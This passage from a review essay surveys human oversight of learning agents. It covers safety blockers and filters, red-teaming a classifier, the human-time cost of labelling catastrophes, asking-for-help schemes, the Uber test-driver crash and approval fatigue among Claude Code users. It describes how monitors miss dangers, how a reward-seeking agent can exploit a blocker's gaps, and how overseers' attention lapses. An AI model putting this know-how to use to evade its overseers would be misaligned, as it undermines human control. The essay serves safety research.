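|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

If L is 0.01 and the distance is 0.5, reusing old advice adds at most half a percentage point to the risk. An agent can therefore rely on advice from nearby situations and ask for help in distant ones. The assumption is reasonable if the description of a situation includes everything that matters for safety. It fails, for example, if an icy road and a wet road have almost the same description but require different actions.

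In practice, a system has to estimate how unfamiliar a state is, and how many dangers it misses depends heavily on where it sets the limit. In one simulated driving test of UNISafe, the filter by Seo and colleagues described earlier, the training data contained no failures. With the limit their procedure chose, the filter recognised 95 per cent of the unsafe states. When they raised the limit by 0.3, it recognised only 43 per cent.

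Their procedure, conformal prediction, guarantees a low rate of false alarms in familiar situations. It cannot guarantee a low rate of misses, because nobody has a representative sample of the unfamiliar dangers. Seo and colleagues also assume that no unknown disturbances or visual distractions appear while the robot is working. The changed conditions in Shithil and Liu's tests included such distractions.

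Detecting unfamiliar situations is also an imperfect substitute for learning to recognise danger. In the block task, a filter trained only on successes, which therefore treated every failure as unfamiliar, let the robot fail in 28 per cent of runs, about as often as the ordinary latent filter. UNISafe prevented more failures, but it controlled the robot 38 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for the ordinary filter, which would be a heavy workload if a person had to provide that control.

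Researchers also disagree about what a system should do when it is uncertain. SEVI hands control to its recovery policy. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, do something closer to the opposite with a simulated four-legged robot. Several critics predict whether the robot will stay on its feet, and the system gives extra weight to the most pessimistic ones. If the proposed action looks unsafe, the system shifts it in the direction that should improve safety most. The size of the shift is proportional to

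1 / (g² + σ²/λ)

where g is how strongly the prediction responds to the action, σ is the disagreement among the critics and λ is a constant. If g and λ are both 1, the shift at σ = 1 is half as large as when the critics agree.

This makes some sense, because critics that disagree about the danger may also be wrong about the way out, and a large correction could topple the robot. The robot stayed up more often than one without the filter on uneven ground and under random shoves. But halving the correction is a poor choice if a reliable alternative exists, such as stopping the car. The disagreement over σ is therefore partly about whether a safe replacement action is available. Both approaches also depend on the critics disagreeing when they are wrong, but the slippery-road test by Cao and Bansal showed that several networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

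Another approach, *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), trains a network to score how likely a person would be to intervene. The agent asks for a demonstration when the score is high, and asks less often as its behaviour comes to match the person's. The network also passes scores back from later steps to earlier ones, so the agent can ask for help before it makes a mistake. However, a score learned from one person's past interventions can be low in a situation that the person has never seen, in which case the agent doesn't ask for help.

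### Producing the dangers on purpose

A red team is a group that constructs cases the blocker is likely to get wrong. Early in training, its members can supply examples of dangers the agent wouldn't reach until later. They can also search for gaps in the blocker before the agent finds them.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) tried this with text instead of actions. A language model continued short stories, and a classifier had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. In the first round, people wrote injuries that the classifier missed. Next, a language model paraphrased those examples. Finally, people used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested substitutes. The classifier was trained on the new examples after each round.

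People using the tool needed 13 minutes on average to find a miss at the start, and 26 minutes after the three rounds. The remaining misses were also less blatant, with more injuries that the text only implied. This is progress, but at that rate one person could still find about 18 misses in an eight-hour day. An agent that explores for millions of steps searches far longer than a person does, though less cleverly.

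The classifier's results on ordinary examples barely changed after the red-teaming. With a threshold low enough to reject about a quarter of harmless continuations, it missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after. An ordinary test could not distinguish the original classifier from the later one, which was twice as hard to fool. For a blocker that faces a reward-seeking agent, the time needed to find a miss may therefore be a more useful measure than the miss rate on a random sample.

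Programs can do part of the searching. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* trains a network to predict which starting conditions will make an agent fail. It reuses data from the agent's training because the finished agent fails too rarely to learn from. In two tests, the search needed 198 and 3,100 times fewer trials than random testing to find failures. A similar search could look for dangers that a blocker misses. It would need a simulator or another place where failures do no harm, and someone to judge whether the cases it finds are dangerous.

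Red teaming also cannot correct failures of perception. In *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning* (2025), people and a robot explored possible hazards together, which improved the robot's ability to plan and carry out tasks safely. The robot still missed some hazards because its perception software did not detect them. Adding more dangerous cases to the rules would not have helped with objects the robot did not detect.

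### Retraining as the agent changes

If the agent keeps changing, the blocker can keep learning too. Lin and colleagues compared their UniIntervene++ with an earlier system, UniIntervene, whose intervention model is trained beforehand and then stays fixed. People had to control the robot for 18.84 per cent of the steps with the fixed model and 0.77 per cent with the one that kept learning. Lin and colleagues suggest that the fixed model did not cover all the failures that the changing agent got into. This is plausible, but UniIntervene++ also had better ways of helping the robot, such as programmed movements for reopening the gripper and trying again, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of continued learning.

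A blocker that retrains only on recent experience may forget old dangers, just as an agent can. Ju and colleagues therefore give their critics a split buffer like the one MBHI uses for its agent. *FAITH* (2026) also keeps old unsafe and borderline examples for its safety filter. *FAITH*'s theoretical guarantee applies to an ideal filter, which the learned filter only approximates.

Predicting further ahead is another possible remedy, but it can make a critic less reliable when conditions differ from those in training. Ju and colleagues trained their critics on flat ground and also tested them on uneven ground with stronger shoves. Predicting half a second ahead worked best. Critics that predicted a full second ahead overfitted to the training conditions and became overcautious in the new ones, which reduced the robot's reward and sometimes made it fall more often.

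The most systematic retraining so far is for software agents. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to check each action that another agent proposes, such as sending a file, and to let it continue, ask for clarification or stop it. After each round, they sorted the checker's errors by type and identified which types of violation had too few examples. Red-team language models then wrote new cases of those types. Each unsafe case had a harmless twin that differed in one detail, such as who was allowed to receive the file. Without the twins, the checker may learn to stop everything that resembles the new dangers.

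The checker also learns from its false alarms. When it repeatedly stops the same kind of harmless action, it writes a rule describing when such an action is acceptable. The training program adopts the rule only if it would allow at least half of the sampled false alarms and none of the known violations used to test it. The test protects against known dangers, but a rule can pass it and still allow a violation that nobody has collected.

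StepSafe scored 53.0 across five benchmarks, where the score is the percentage of dangers caught minus the percentage of harmless actions stopped. The best earlier open-source checker scored 46.2. A checker that caught 80 per cent of dangers and stopped 27 per cent of harmless actions would also score 53, so such a system is still far from reliable enough to be the only safeguard against a catastrophe.

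Once the blocker is retrained to cover the corner in Road Runner, the agent no longer gains by dying there, but it keeps exploring and can find other dangers the blocker misses. One way to end this cycle is to stop the agent from learning. Chen and Nan (2026), in *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, put a safety critic in front of a trained policy that no longer changes. The critic accepts low-risk actions, slightly corrects riskier ones and hands over to a recovery policy when a collision is likely. Collision rates fell in all their test tasks. A fixed policy cannot learn to exploit the critic's errors, but this protection is available only after training.

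## How much human time does oversight take?

A blocker learns from labelled examples, and an overseer has to watch every step the agent takes while producing them. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time this takes with a short formula. If the overseer needs t seconds per observation and the training set contains N observations, the total time is

C = t × N

Most of these observations are safe. If one observation in ρ is a catastrophe and the blocker needs N_cat examples of catastrophes, the overseer has to look at ρ × N_cat observations, so

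C = t × ρ × N_cat

In Pong, the overseer needed 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the blocker learned from 120 catastrophes. This gives

0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

The time was this short because the danger was simple and the untrained agent kept heading for it. After 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and ρ rose to about 100,000. Suppose the overseer had started with an agent that had already learned this caution in a similar environment. The same 120 examples would have taken

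0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days

Teaching the blocker to keep a paddle away from the bottom of the screen would take a person 110 days working around the clock, or 67 weeks at 40 hours a week.

Such an agent would still need a blocker, because nobody can be sure that its caution carries over fully to the new environment.

Saunders and colleagues also consider Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores many rooms, and suppose that walking off a ledge and dying counts as a catastrophe. They estimate that 2017 algorithms might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, and that a person would need at least a year to watch those frames. At 0.1 seconds per frame, which they treat as the limit of human speed, it would take 116 days without a break, or almost a year of eight-hour days. At the 0.8 seconds measured in Pong, it would take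 two and a half years without a break.

In this game, how long the overseer has to watch is a bigger problem than the number of examples. The agent might fall off a ledge 120 times in the first room, but the overseer would have to keep watching until the agent had reached the last room.

### Why a careful agent takes longer to oversee

The formula implies that the better an agent is at avoiding danger, the longer its overseer has to work. Saunders and colleagues point out that agents which learn from less data can therefore need more human time.

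Suppose the blocker needs about 120 attempted catastrophes, and an agent attempts one every 166 observations until it learns to avoid the zone, then one every 100,000. If learning takes 200,000 observations, the agent attempts about 1,200 catastrophes first, ten times as many as the blocker needs. An agent that learns a hundred times as fast attempts only 12, so the overseer has to wait for the other 108 at the lower rate, which takes 100 days.

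HIRL contributes to the problem because it penalizes the agent for every blocked action. Each intervention gives the blocker an example to learn from, but the penalty discourages the agent from trying such actions again, so further examples become rarer.

Rare dangers are also hard to watch for. With one catastrophe per 100,000 observations, the overseer would watch for an average of 22 hours between catastrophes. If they missed one, they would have to watch for another 22 hours, on average, to find a replacement example.

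Faster learning helps in a game like Montezuma's Revenge, where the overseer is waiting for the agent to reach new places, but it hurts when the overseer is waiting for the agent to make more mistakes in places it already knows.

### Reducing each factor

The table shows how the time for Pong changes with each factor.

| Case | Seconds per label | Observations per catastrophe | Catastrophes needed | Time |
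|---|---|---|---|---|
| New agent | 0.8 | 166 | 120 | 4.4 hours |
| New agent, fastest labels | 0.1 | 166 | 120 | 33 minutes |
| New agent, half the examples | 0.8 | 166 | 60 | 2.2 hours |
| Careful agent | 0.8 | 100,000 | 120 | 110 days |
| Careful agent, fastest labels | 0.1 | 100,000 | 120 | 14 days |

Faster labelling can reduce the time by a factor of eight at most. The number of examples can also fall if the blocker learns more from each one. Saunders and colleagues suggest having the overseer explain what made an action catastrophic. Only the catastrophes need explaining, and if fewer of them are needed, the overseer also watches fewer of the safe observations that come with them. If each explanation took ten seconds and the explanations halved the number of examples needed, the overseer of the new agent would spend ten minutes explaining and save 2.2 hours of watching.

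However, even if a blocker can learn from few examples, showing that it is reliable takes many. Bounding its miss rate at one in 1,000 would require 3,000 test catastrophes, which would take 111 hours to collect, even from the new agent.

Reducing ρ, the number of observations per catastrophe, could save by far the most human time. Saunders and colleagues propose doing this with agents that explore aggressively at first, or that have learned in a simulation to seek out catastrophes. If every tenth observation were a catastrophe, the overseer would have 120 examples after 16 minutes.

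Having the agent deliberately seek danger need not increase the risk per example. Collecting 120 examples gives the overseer 120 chances to miss one, whether it takes 16 minutes or 110 days, and the overseer is probably more alert when an example comes every eight seconds. The plan requires that the overseer can stop each attempt in time and the agent stops seeking danger afterwards.

### Starting next to the obstacle

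Xu and colleagues used two such methods to collect labels for MBHI. They sometimes started the agent near the obstacle, and they hid the environment's penalty for hitting it, so that the agent would not quickly learn to stay away. Labelling took about three hours for the puck tasks and for a robot arm, and about five hours for a simulated four-legged robot.

At about 0.1 seconds per label, an overseer can label 108,000 observations in three hours and 180,000 in five. This is roughly five to nine times as many as in Pong, in a similar amount of time. Labelling was quick because the overseer only had to recognise contact with an obstacle.

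Hiding the penalty makes the agent collide more often, so this procedure is suitable only where collisions are harmless, as with a simulated puck. It could not be used to train a car near pedestrians.

Xu and colleagues mention two alternatives. One is to use old logs that contain catastrophes, which requires that catastrophes have already happened. The other is to block a step before the agent takes it, and label the step unsafe if the agent could not be rescued afterwards. This avoids the collision, but the overseer must judge when the puck can no longer stop. That judgement would take longer than 0.1 seconds, and MBHI's dynamics model was supposed to relieve the overseer of it.

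### Labelling behaviour that never happened

An overseer can also label imagined collisions, as Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) propose in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. Their method, ReQueST, trains a dynamics model on recorded experience and uses it to generate short imaginary runs. A person labels these runs, and a neural network learns to predict the labels, including which states are unsafe.

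ReQueST searches for imaginary runs whose labels should be especially informative. It looks for runs with a very high or very low predicted reward, runs on which several networks disagree, and runs unlike those the person has already labelled. A very low predicted reward often means danger, so the person can label dangerous runs without waiting for the agent to make a rare mistake.

Using imagined observations makes ρ, the number of observations per catastrophe in the time-cost formula, independent of how careful the agent is. If half of the imagined observations showed a catastrophe, 120 examples of catastrophes would take 0.8 × 2 × 120 = 192 seconds of human time, or about three minutes, even for the agent that would otherwise need 110 days.

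The 2019 experiments, a two-dimensional navigation task and a car-racing game, used simulated people. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with human contractors. The agent had to collect objects in a three-dimensional world seen in first person. The contractors provided safe recordings for the dynamics model and then feedback for the reward model. The resulting agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained by standard reinforcement learning.

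A tenfold reduction is substantial and shows that people can judge model-generated scenes in a fairly complex world. But the method depends on how well the model can generate dangers that are missing from its safe recordings. For example, the faulty world model in the driving test by Seo and colleagues would have given a person nothing dangerous to label. ReQueST also needs existing recordings, which Xu and colleagues' setting rules out. An overseer could produce them by blocking a new agent for a while, but that would also take human time.

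### Asking only when it matters

Another way to save time is to let the agent work alone and ask for help when it needs it. Frye and Feige, in *Parenting* (2019), make this depend on how familiar the agent's surroundings are. In their grid worlds, the surroundings are the four cells next to the agent. If the agent has already asked f times in the same surroundings, it asks again with probability

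pᶠ

The agent always asks the first time. If p is 0.5, the probability of asking falls to one in eight after three questions, while at p = 0.99 it is still 97 per cent. When the agent asks, it proposes two actions. The person can choose one, accept either or reject both. If the person rejects both, the agent proposes two others. The agent then learns to predict which actions the person prefers. It can also show the person pairs of recordings and ask which behaviour was better.

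In one test, the agent had to reach a goal without falling into the water. The table shows averages over 1,000 training runs.

| Method | Deaths during training | Questions before acting | Comparisons of recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2,300 | 0 | 0 |
| Comparisons only | 47 | 0 | 51 |
| Parenting, p = 0.5 | 15 | 25 | 6 |
| Parenting, p = 0.99 | 0.6 | 49 | 0 |

The most cautious agent needed about as many answers as the agent that only compared recordings, but it got them before acting, which reduced deaths from 47 to 0.6. At ten seconds per answer, 49 questions would take about eight minutes.

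Larger problems would require many more questions. The grid world has few different surroundings, whereas a camera on a car almost never records the same picture twice, so the agent would need a reliable measure of similarity. The person's role was also played by a program that never made mistakes. To train an agent to water plants better than its teacher, Frye and Feige used 1,000 questions for each of four recording lengths.

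Familiarity is also an imperfect guide to danger. An agent may still handle a difficult junction badly after many visits, and it may need no help in an unfamiliar but empty car park. AIM, the method from *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, therefore has the agent request help when its action probably differs most from an expert's.

AIM's network learns to give the expert's actions a score of −1 and the agent's actions a score of +1 wherever the two differ by more than a set amount. The agent asks for help when its proposed action scores higher than 95 per cent of its actions in states it visited on its own. The expert then steers until the agent's proposed actions nearly match the expert's. On a simulated road with cones and a roadblock, AIM asked for help only near these obstacles, while ThriftyDAgger, an older method that relies on uncertainty,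 also asked on straight stretches.

In a larger driving test, both methods used about 2,000 steps of expert help. The agent trained with AIM succeeded in 82 per cent of test drives and the one trained with ThriftyDAgger in 58 per cent, while the expert managed 84 per cent. The expert was in control for 24 per cent of steps with AIM and 21 per cent with ThriftyDAgger, but the agent learned more from the help it received with AIM. The 40 per cent improvement that the paper reports in takeover cost and learning efficiency therefore doesn't mean that AIM asked for help 40 per cent less often. In a simpler navigation task, AIM did need less help, using 400 expert steps instead of 2,000, and its success rate was 63 per cent instead of 42.

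All these experts were neural networks, and the driving expert had trained for 20 million steps. AIM also needs an expert who can demonstrate the right action, so it doesn't suit an overseer who can only recognise danger. The size of the difference between two actions doesn't always match the danger, because a small difference in steering can be fatal at the edge of a cliff and a large difference may be harmless on an empty road.

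*Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, by Xue, An and Yan, tests a related idea with real people. Its method, AGSA, trains a separate gating agent to decide when to hand control to a person. The person steers for a few steps, says whether the handover was justified, and compares this stretch of driving with their previous one. The gating agent learns from both answers. The driving agent receives a reward of −1 for the action that led to the handover, and does not copy the person's steering, which may be clumsy.

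The participants were students with little or no experience with the driving simulator. The researchers added random delays and changes of speed to make the participants' control less reliable. Training lasted 20,000 steps with each method, and every collision or departure from the road added to the safety cost.

| Method | Steps that needed a person | Safety cost in training | Successful test drives |
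|---|---|---|---|
| PVP, person always watching | 20,000 | 64 | 17% |
| RLIF, person always watching | 20,000 | 63 | 19% |
| AGSA | 7,900 | 51 | 40% |

AGSA needed a person for 60 per cent fewer steps and still had a lower safety cost. Survey participants rated the concentration it required at 1.6 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for PVP and 4.7 for RLIF. But its safety cost was still 51, far from zero, and once trained, the AGSA agent had a higher safety cost per test drive than the RLIF agent (5.8 compared with 3.9). The AGSA agent succeeded more often, so it may have driven further and met more hazards.

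People who stop watching also need time to understand the situation when the agent asks for help. Participants in the AGSA study could pause the simulator, but a real car at 50 km/h travels almost 14 metres in one second. An agent driving on the road would have to ask early enough for the person to look up, understand the danger and act.

### How much asking is enough?

Plaut and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an agent can ask less and less often without giving up safety. If μₜ(x, a) is again the probability of avoiding catastrophe, now at step t, and m(x) the mentor's action, the agent's regret after T steps is

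R = Π μₜ(xₜ, m(xₜ)) − Π μₜ(xₜ, aₜ)

where each product runs over all T steps. The regret is the mentor's chance of getting through the whole period safely minus the agent's chance. For their algorithm, both the expected regret and the share of steps with a question approach zero as T grows.

Plaut and colleagues bound the total risk instead of the average, which is a much stronger guarantee than learning theory usually gives. An algorithm that makes 1,000 errors in the first million steps and 10,000 in the first 100 million would normally count as successful, because its average number of errors per step approaches zero, but it would be unacceptable if each error were a catastrophe.

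The number of questions, by contrast, may keep growing as long as their share of all steps falls. If it grows like the square root of the number of steps, the agent asks 10,000 questions in 100 million steps, which would take a little over two hours to answer at 0.8 seconds each. Watching every frame of Montezuma's Revenge at the same speed would take two and a half years. The actual saving depends on the problem, and the person would still have to be available for questions at any time.

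The guarantee has several conditions. One, described earlier, is that advice for one situation is nearly as safe in similar situations. Another is that the algorithm knows a class of possible policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn.

Even a simple rule can fail this test. For example, the mentor might brake whenever an obstacle is closer than some distance d, which the agent has to learn. If d could be anywhere between 0 and 100 metres, an adversary can present an obstacle at 50 metres, then keep presenting one at the middle of whatever range remains. Because distances can be arbitrarily close together, there is always another case that the mentor's earlier responses don't settle. This class of rules therefore has infinite Littlestone dimension.

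The algorithm can still learn such a rule if situations arise randomly enough. Plaut and colleagues require that no small region of situations be too likely. For example, a region that covers 1 per cent of all possible situations might have to account for no more than 10 per cent of those that arise. An agent that keeps returning to one spot, like the bird in the corner in Road Runner, could break this condition.

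The mentor's policy must stay fixed, which excludes an overseer who becomes tired or changes their standards. The mentor also has to answer before the situation changes. The agent's safety is measured against the mentor's, so if the mentor has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the guarantee allows the agent nearly the same chance.

Finally, the mentor has to provide an action instead of just judging whether one is safe. This makes little difference if the only choices are "keep going" and "brake", because a mentor who judges one unsafe will choose the other.

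The original guarantee covers only avoiding catastrophe, so an agent could satisfy it without doing anything useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends the approach to Markov decision processes in which the agent also earns a reward and nobody resets the environment. The agent's regret and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than the number of steps.

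### Letting a program do the rescuing

Researchers can also train a program to rescue the agent. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) do this for a robot arm in *UniIntervene*. They argue that people who supervise robots spend most of their effort on robots that are stuck, not on robots that are in danger. Their system estimates the robot's progress V at each step and calculates

risk = (1 − V) × (weighted sum of recent shortfalls in progress)

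where recent steps count for more. A shortfall is the difference between the expected and actual progress in one step. A brief pause adds little, but a long one eventually triggers a rescue. The same pause counts eight times as much at V = 0.2 as at V = 0.9, because the robot has more of the task left to do.

The system then searches its memory for a similar earlier problem and takes the successful state that followed as its goal. A separate policy moves the robot towards this goal. Across five tasks, people controlled the robot for 14.6 per cent of steps, compared with 34.3 per cent under HIL-SERL, in which a person makes all the corrections. The average success rate rose from 81 to 88 per cent.

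But "risk" in this formula means a lack of progress. A car driving quickly towards its destination would be rated low-risk even if it drove through a group of pedestrians, so the system would not intervene. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that people are still needed for rare and unsafe failures.

UniIntervene++, the successor by Lin and colleagues, treats each period in which the robot's policy works alone as a test. The robot passes if it advances far enough along a demonstrated path without straying too far from it. Several passes in a row lengthen the next test, and a safety failure shortens it. During training on a task with a ring, the policy's share of control rose from 36 to 91 per cent, and its success rate from zero to 88 per cent.

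The robot had some kind of help for 56 per cent of steps, nearly all of it automatic. People controlled the robot for only 0.77 per cent of steps, as reported earlier, but that figure leaves out the work of recording demonstrations and writing programs for the automatic help. In two tasks where the researchers removed the programmed movements, the robot never succeeded.

The share of steps under human control also varies between studies. When HIL-SERL was used to train a robot to wipe a whiteboard, people controlled the robot for 30.5 per cent of steps in the experiments of Deng and colleagues and 63.1 per cent in those of Lin and colleagues. Both used the same type of robot arm, so the difference may come from the operators' habits or details of the set-up.

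The figures include only the time people spend steering, not watching. Training on the ring task took 131 minutes, and a person steered for 0.30 per cent of the steps, or about 24 seconds. But Lin and colleagues keep a person as the last safeguard, and someone who has to stop any catastrophe must watch for all 131 minutes. The formula C = t × N counts every observation the person has to check, so by this measure the automatic help saves no time.

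## How well does it work with real people and machines?

A person who watches a robot for two hours and steers it for half a minute has almost nothing to do, but must react at once if something goes wrong. Test drivers of self-driving cars have the same job. On 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian after its test driver looked away.

### A safety driver who looked away

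*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a self-driving car that hit a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in the evening. An operator sat at the wheel to take over if necessary, and had been at work for about 19 minutes. The NTSB found that she was looking down towards her phone until about one second before the impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour (63 km/h).

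The operator looked up one second before the impact, which was too late to stop the car. It was travelling at 17.4 metres per second. If she had braked fully the instant she looked up, and the brakes had slowed the car by 7 metres per second every second, it would still have hit the pedestrian at about 28 km/h. To stop in time, she had to brake at least 1.25 seconds before the impact. If people need a second to react, she had to be watching the road at least 2.25 seconds before it.

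The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to Bus and Motorcoach News' *plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. If the operator could have seen the pedestrian that early, the operator could have looked away for about three more seconds and still stopped the car. The pedestrian was wearing dark clothes, so the real margin was probably smaller.

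WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that the car's software recognised a bicycle moving into its path only 1.2 seconds before the crash, too late to brake safely. The software's designers had not allowed for people who cross outside a crosswalk. Test cars carry an operator to cover gaps like this one, but the operator and the software failed at the same moment.

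The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. The newspaper Dawn reported that it also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of its operators and a lack of measures against "automation complacency", the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. I think anyone who designs an overseer's job has to expect lapses of attention.

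Attention also declines in work that needs no quick reactions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs computer programs and can ask its user to approve each command. In the experiment, 1,053 paid testers each received a clearly dangerous command in place of one approval request. Only 143 of them (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

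Nobody had told these testers to watch for danger, and their own files were not at risk, so a dedicated overseer should do much better. The decline is more worrying than the low average, because an overseer may be paying the least attention by the time the agent's dangerous actions have become rare.

Even a very attentive overseer will probably miss some dangers if there are enough of them, as will a blocker, so close attention is not enough when every danger must be caught. Asking the overseer for fewer decisions may help. Claude Code's users reject 3 per cent of requests to approve single actions but 39 per cent of the plans it presents, although they may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

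### The same video, a different moment

Even an attentive overseer can be inconsistent about when to intervene. For *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 100 videos of a robot failing at 52 tasks. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would have intervened. More than half of the interventions differed in timing by over 10 frames, or a third of a second. For one operator, 13 per cent differed by more than 100 frames, or 3.3 seconds.

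People would probably agree more closely on when to stop a car heading for a pedestrian than on when to stop a robot fumbling with an object, because the robot goes wrong gradually. The timing of an intervention also affects what the agent learns. In this system, the robot loses 1 point for the step just before an intervention. If it makes ten decisions a second and the operator reacts a third of a second late, the penalty falls about three steps after the mistake, perhaps on an action that was already correcting it.

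GAINS estimates the spread of an action's possible outcomes, while most methods estimate only the average. Two neural networks each produce 25 numbers, called quantiles, that run from the worst likely outcome to the best. Before the robot acts, it draws several candidate actions from its policy, averages only the lower quantiles of each and takes the action with the highest average.

Suppose one action is certain to return 6 points, while another returns 10 points with probability 0.8 and −1 with probability 0.2. The risky action has the higher average, at 7.8. But the average over its worst half of outcomes is

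(0.2 × (−1) + 0.3 × 10) / 0.5 = 5.6

so a robot that considers only the worst half prefers the certain 6. If it considers the worst 70 per cent, the risky action scores about 6.9 and wins again.

Zhang and colleagues had their robot consider the worst half of possible outcomes in two simulated tasks and the worst 70 per cent in the other two, so it was only mildly pessimistic. That may be enough when the worst outcome is a box pushed off a table. To guard against a catastrophe, the robot would have to consider much rarer outcomes, but it learned more slowly when it considered only the worst tenth.

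In the simulated tasks, people decided when to intervene and a trained program supplied the corrections. In the box-arranging task, GAINS succeeded in 94 per cent of attempts, and its finished policy caused no safety violations. Without the pessimistic choice of actions, the success rate was 13.4 per cent lower and training caused 28 more violations on average. Two real robot arms learned to pick up a spoon and insert a USB plug. They reached a success rate above 90 per cent within 35 to 60 minutes, counting any attempt that needed human help as a failure.

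### Corrections of uneven quality

People's movements after they take over also vary. Much current work on this problem builds on HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues introduced in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024). HIL-SERL combines recorded demonstrations with corrections a person makes during training. It stores the human's actions separately and draws on them often, because they contain most of the early successes.

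Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, object to treating all corrections alike, because people are better at some parts of a task than others. In one of their tasks, a robot hangs a decorative knot on a hook. The operators picked up the knot in much the same way each time, but their movements varied widely where the task required precision.

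Their method, SiLRI, fits a normal distribution to the human's actions in each state, with mean β(s) and standard deviation σ(s). The robot's action π(s) should stay close to the human's mean, but it has more freedom where σ is large:

‖π(s) − β(s)‖² ≤ 6σ(s) + 0.1

Actions are scaled from −1 to 1. Where the human is consistent (σ = 0.01), the squared distance may be at most 0.16. Where σ is 0.2, the limit rises to 1.3, so the robot can act quite differently from the human.

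SiLRI enforces this limit with a weight λ(s), which grows in states where the robot exceeds the limit and shrinks elsewhere. The policy then maximises

[Q(s, π(s)) − λ(s)‖π(s) − β(s)‖²] / (1 + λ(s))

The robot follows only its own value estimates when λ is 0 and only imitates the human when λ is very large. In a cabinet-opening task, the average λ quickly rose above 1 and later settled at about 0.3, so the robot relied more on imitation at first and more on its own experience later.

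Zhao and colleagues tested SiLRI on eight tasks with two types of robot arm. After 15 minutes of training, SiLRI opened a cabinet in about 90 per cent of attempts. Two other reinforcement-learning methods, including HIL-SERL, needed 10 to 20 minutes longer to reach that rate. After an hour, SiLRI hung up a knot every time. HG-DAgger, which only imitates people, fell to 40 per cent in the knot task as operators added more clumsy corrections. SiLRI's success rate fell from 100 to 53 per cent when someone moved the knot just before the robot picked it up.

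Consistent operators can still be unsafe. An operator who always passes too close to an obstacle has a small σ, so SiLRI would copy the habit. And if people's corrections vary because a situation is dangerous and confusing, SiLRI gives the robot the most freedom in that situation.

The instructions to the operators also show that preventing accidents was not the main purpose. The first time the robot went badly off course, the operator was supposed to let it continue until time ran out. The operator was to step in early only after the robot had gone badly off course twice in the same place. This gives the robot useful experience, but an overseer who must prevent every catastrophe cannot work this way. The researchers could allow it because fixed limits kept the robot's hand inside a small space, about 21 by 22 by 19 centimetres when it was closing a bin. Those limits are a written safety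 rule, which the setting of Xu and colleagues lacks.

### Robots in corridors and car parks

Collisions matter more with mobile robots because they move among people. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) trained a four-legged robot and a four-wheeled delivery robot with a method called PVP4Real. The robots had no prior training and received no reward. A person watched and took over with a joystick when necessary.

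PVP4Real assigns a value of 1 to the person's actions and −1 to the actions they override, as the system in *From Learning to Mastery* does. It then spreads these values to earlier steps, as in Q-learning but with no reward term, and trains the policy to imitate the person's actions. The robots made five decisions a second, and 2,000 decisions were enough for each task, so a person supervised for about seven minutes. Including computing time, training took less than 15 minutes.

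The delivery robot learned to drive along a corridor 2.5 metres wide. In 20 trials of each type, it drove straight ahead in 100 per cent of trials, passed fixed obstacles in 85 per cent, passed moving people in 90 per cent, and stopped for someone who suddenly stepped in front of it in 100 per cent. A policy that only imitated a similar amount of human driving succeeded in 25, 50, 45 and 60 per cent of trials respectively. In a separate task, the four-legged robot followed a walking person in all 100 trials, including 20 with a sharp turn that nobody had demonstrated.

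Seven minutes of human time is very little, but a robot that fails to get past a moving person in 2 of 20 trials is not ready to work unsupervised, even if in some of those failures it just got stuck.

Robot arms now learn harder tasks. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, interpret each takeover as a comparison, in which the person's action h is better than the robot's rejected action r. Their method moves the robot's current action a towards h and away from r by reducing

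g(s) × (‖a − h‖ − ‖a − r‖)

The factor g(s) determines how much the comparison matters in state s. Its target is σ(Q(s, h) − Q(s, a)), where σ is the function from the Bradley-Terry model that maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The target is 0.73 if the robot's value estimates put the person's action 1 point above its own, and 0.27 if they put it 1 point below. The person therefore has less influence in states where the robot's own action appears to be better.

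The table shows how often a real robot arm succeeded without help after training.

| Task | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | HG-DAgger | OHP-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a bell from above | 98% | 100% | 64% | 100% |
| Push a ball | 36% | 46% | 26% | 70% |
| Move a sandbag | 16% | 66% | 12% | 68% |

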